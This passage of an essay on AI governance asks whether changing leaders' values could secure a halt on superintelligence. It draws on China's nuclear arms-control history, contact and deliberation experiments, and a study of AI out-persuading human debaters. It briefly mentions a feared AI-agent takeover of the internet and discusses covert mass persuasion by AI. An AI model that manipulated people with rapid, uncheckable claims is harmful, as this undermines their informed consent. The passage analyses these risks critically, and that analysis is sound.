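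China's refusal can be explained without unusual values. Wu (2025) points out in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* that the three powers wanted China in the treaty so that it would not get the bomb. China risked little by making its counter-proposal, since it had no bombs to destroy and the others were unlikely to give up theirs.

| Year | What China did | What joining cost it, or would have cost it |
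|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Rejected the partial test ban | A serious obstacle to a bomb it had not yet tested |
| 1980 | Took part in the Conference on Disarmament | Very little |
| 1992 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Some freedom to export nuclear technology, but none of its own weapons |
| 1996 | Signed the comprehensive test ban | The chance to catch up, after 45 tests to America's 1,050 |

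China's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 is weak evidence that what China wanted had changed, even though it looks like the most dramatic reversal. The treaty recognises any country that exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, so China could join and keep its arsenal. Its signing of the test ban in 1996 is better evidence because the ban held back its weapons programme, which Wu says was locked at a low technical level.

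In *Social States*, Johnston (2007) attributes China's growing cooperation to socialization. He argues that Chinese officials accepted tighter limits on their country because they spent more time with foreign counterparts in security institutions. He describes three processes: mimicking (copying others while learning how an institution works), social influence (seeking approval and avoiding disgrace) and persuasion (adopting new beliefs or principles).

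Of these, only persuasion could change values in the strict sense, and Johnston claims it only for China's participation in a regional forum run by the Southeast Asian states, according to a review by Ambrosetti (2010), also titled *Social States*. Johnston attributes China's signing of the test-ban treaty to social influence. Non-Western states had condemned the tests China carried out between 1993 and 1996, and its diplomats wanted to preserve its image as a responsible great power. If China's leaders had always wanted respect, their incentives changed because testing had begun to lose them that respect.

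Johnston's account of the early 1980s is consistent with a change in who decided China's policy, which could shift the country's position even if its generals did not change their minds. After China joined the Conference on Disarmament, its foreign ministry built up a group of arms control experts, who competed with the army and the weapons scientists and came to lead policy coordination.

Ambrosetti also doubts the claim about persuasion, because part of the evidence is official speeches and media coverage, and because Chinese leaders may have joined the regional forum to counter American pressure. He objects to treating reputation as separate from power, since a government with a good reputation can often get more of what it wants. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, adds that Johnston relied largely on anonymous interviews in a field that China keeps very secret.

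A change of leaders is a simpler explanation for the first steps. Mao died in 1976, and China was taking part in the Conference within four years. But his successors waited another sixteen years to sign the comprehensive test ban, and by then they had their own arsenal.

If China had adopted a new view of nuclear weapons, we might expect its restraint to have lasted. Wu cites estimates that China's stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, and says that Beijing still tends to see arms control as a tool that stronger powers use to hold it back. China's white paper of November 2025, published by China Daily, claims that the country has the "most stable, consistent and predictable nuclear policy" of any nuclear power. This is self-praise, but it is consistent with Wu's view that China's underlying aims have been fairly constant. Changed interests and changed leaders probably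 explain most of China's path, and socialization helps to explain why it signed a treaty that put it at a disadvantage.

### Whether AI leaves enough time

China took 35 years to go from Mao's speech to joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and 16 to go from joining the Conference on Disarmament to signing the test ban. At the faster pace, the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 would produce a comparable signature in 2042. Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Even if that took ten times as long, socialization would come too late to bring about the first halt.

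Changing what people want could still help to preserve a halt. A halt would need many inspectors and officials, who would acquire a stake in it, as China's arms control experts did in their treaties. Wu credits unofficial nuclear dialogues since the mid-1980s with training young Chinese scholars and building that community of experts. He regrets that the Pentagon stopped supporting some of the dialogues in 2019, and notes that the first Trump administration tried and failed to shame China into negotiations in 2020.

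### Contact, conversation and deliberation

Experiments can separate causes better than history can, because researchers assign people to groups at random. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Salma Mousa (2020) assigned Christians displaced by the Islamic State either to all-Christian football teams or to teams that included Muslims. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and to be training with Muslims six months later. They became friendlier to the Muslims they played with, but they were not much more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, and their attitudes to Muslims in general did not change consistently.

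Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed 27 randomised experiments on contact between groups in *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (2019). On average, contact reduced prejudice by about 0.39 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person past roughly 15% of the population. The effect was much weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice, which is probably the closest match to hostility between nations.

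Conversation has smaller effects, but they can last. For *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman sent 230 canvassers to talk with 6,869 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first experiment, arguments alone had no effect. When the canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and did not judge them, prejudice and opposition to inclusive policies fell by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. A shift of that size would move a typical person past about 3% of the population.

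Deliberation can do more, at least for a while. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend of discussion. The participants became much less polarised on policy and much less hostile to the other party than a control group. Reduced hostility is more useful for agreeing a halt than new opinions on taxes. But these voters had agreed to talk with their opponents, which a ruler who wants his rival crushed might not do.

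### AI as a persuader

AI could make persuasion far cheaper. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. In the first experiment, AI moved them about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, and members of the public moved them 4.7.

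The debaters had researched the issues and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Training them against the AI that had beaten them barely helped. The AI lost its advantage over the trained debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. In the last experiment, professional fundraisers and AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised nearly 15 pence more per person.

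These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

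None of the four experiments measured values. A person can support a policy more because she has learned about its consequences, or give more to charity because she has learned what a pound can buy. Since the number of factual claims predicted the effect so well, many participants probably changed their factual beliefs. To detect a change in values, researchers could survey people before and after a conversation, using the kind of survey that specifies what risk to assume.

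Persuasion that changes only beliefs could still matter a great deal, because beliefs and distrust seem to explain most of the refusals so far. A conversation whose effects wear off within months could swing a vote held the next morning, either for or against a halt.

### When influence is legitimate

Trying to change someone's values seems legitimate when she is given reasons she can assess, knows who is trying to influence her and why, and can refuse without penalty. A doctor who tells a dying negotiator what her grandchildren stand to lose, and leaves the decision to her, meets all three conditions. An official who hints that she will lose her place in a drug trial unless she becomes more public-spirited fails the third.

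Mass persuasion by AI could easily fail to meet these conditions. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, faster than anyone could check them. Participants in the experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. They had consented to a study and could end the conversation after two exchanges, but nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine. That is acceptable in an experiment with ethical approval, but a government that did the same to another country's voters would be manipulating them, even if every claim was true.

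Values can also change without anyone trying to influence them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster called the results *adaptive preferences*. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's desires have adjusted to what he can get, without his noticing. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately shaping one's own character and from learning from experience. One way to tell them apart is to bring the grapes within reach. If the fox wants them again, his preference was adaptive.

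If most people say, twenty years into a halt, that they never really wanted to live for centuries, they may simply have stopped wanting what they could not have, though supporters of the halt might take it as a sign that the halt was right. The dying negotiator can argue that healthy people already think this way about ageing, because nobody has ever been able to avoid it. Häggström expected people to scoff at gambling for a thousand years of life, and the negotiator would see that as resignation more than wisdom.

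The same suspicion applies to people who favor superintelligence. If they believe that nobody can stop it, they have a motive to decide that they welcome it. If their enthusiasm disappeared once a reliable halt was available, it was an adaptive preference too.

### A drug that removes hatred

If a harmless pill could remove a hostile ruler's hatred of a rival without changing anything else, including the ruler's caution, a ruler who took it would value a halt at 0.60 instead of 0.40 and would sign.

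He will not willingly take the pill if his hatred is wholehearted. Judged by his current values, the pill leads to a halt worth 0.40 when he could have a race worth 0.49, which is also why he refuses the halt. This seriously limits changing values by consent, because those whose preferences are hardest to reconcile have the least reason to agree to a change. If part of him is ashamed of the hatred, and losing it is worth another 0.10 to him, he will take the pill. He might also accept a swap in which his rival takes one too.

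Now suppose that an ally of the halt slips the pill into his tea. He signs the next day, feels better than he has in years, and is grateful when he learns what happened. His gratitude proves very little, because a drug that changes someone's values also changes the standard by which he judges it. A pill that made supporters of a halt indifferent to human extinction would leave them grateful too. Before taking the pill, he did not know about it, so he could not assess or refuse it.

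Even so, the tea can look like the lesser evil, because a coalition might otherwise have to bomb a data centre and kill people. If one harmless pill really were the only alternative to a 30% risk of extinction, it would be hard to insist on leaving the ruler's hatred intact.

But a halt has to last long after the signing. The ruler's colleagues could fairly say that he was not himself when he signed, and repudiate the agreement. Every other leader would start to wonder whether his own tea had been drugged, and whether his sympathy for a treaty was really his. A bombed government at least knows what its enemies did and can keep arguing with them.

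### Granting the same right to others

Anyone who claims a right to change what others want because the stakes are so high must be prepared for others to use the same right on them. Supporters of a halt might claim this right over hostile rulers and successionists. But successionists also think the stakes are enormous, and they could claim an equal right to cure people of their attachment to the human species. A hostile ruler could likewise claim a right to make his rival's citizens docile.

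One reply is that the symmetry is false, because wanting to prevent extinction is better than wanting to cause it. That may be true, but every party believes this of its own cause, and a rule that lets those who are right manipulate the rest would permit anyone who felt sure to do so. Another reply is that a person who endangers billions gives up some of his immunity from interference, as an attacker does. This justifies stopping him but doesn't obviously justify changing what he wants, since a halt only requires him to refrain from building superintelligence.

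In practice, the right would also favour whoever had the best tools. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive AI could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company that opposed a halt might own the most persuasive system, so supporters of a halt would probably hurt their own cause by making covert persuasion respectable.

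Open argument passes the test much more easily because each side can allow the other to use it. Influence between states also tends to run both ways. *Pathways to socialisation* (2022) observes that China and the United States each accept some parts of the international order and contest others, which makes it hard to say who is socialising whom. Johnston's book focuses on what the institutions did to Chinese officials, and Olson complains that it leaves out how the other participants changed.

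Supporters of a halt would have to accept that the exchange may change what they want too. They can tell the dying negotiator that eight billion lives outweigh her own. She can answer that about 62 million people die during each year of delay, and ask them to picture a few of those people. Some of her listeners will have sick parents, and she may persuade them.
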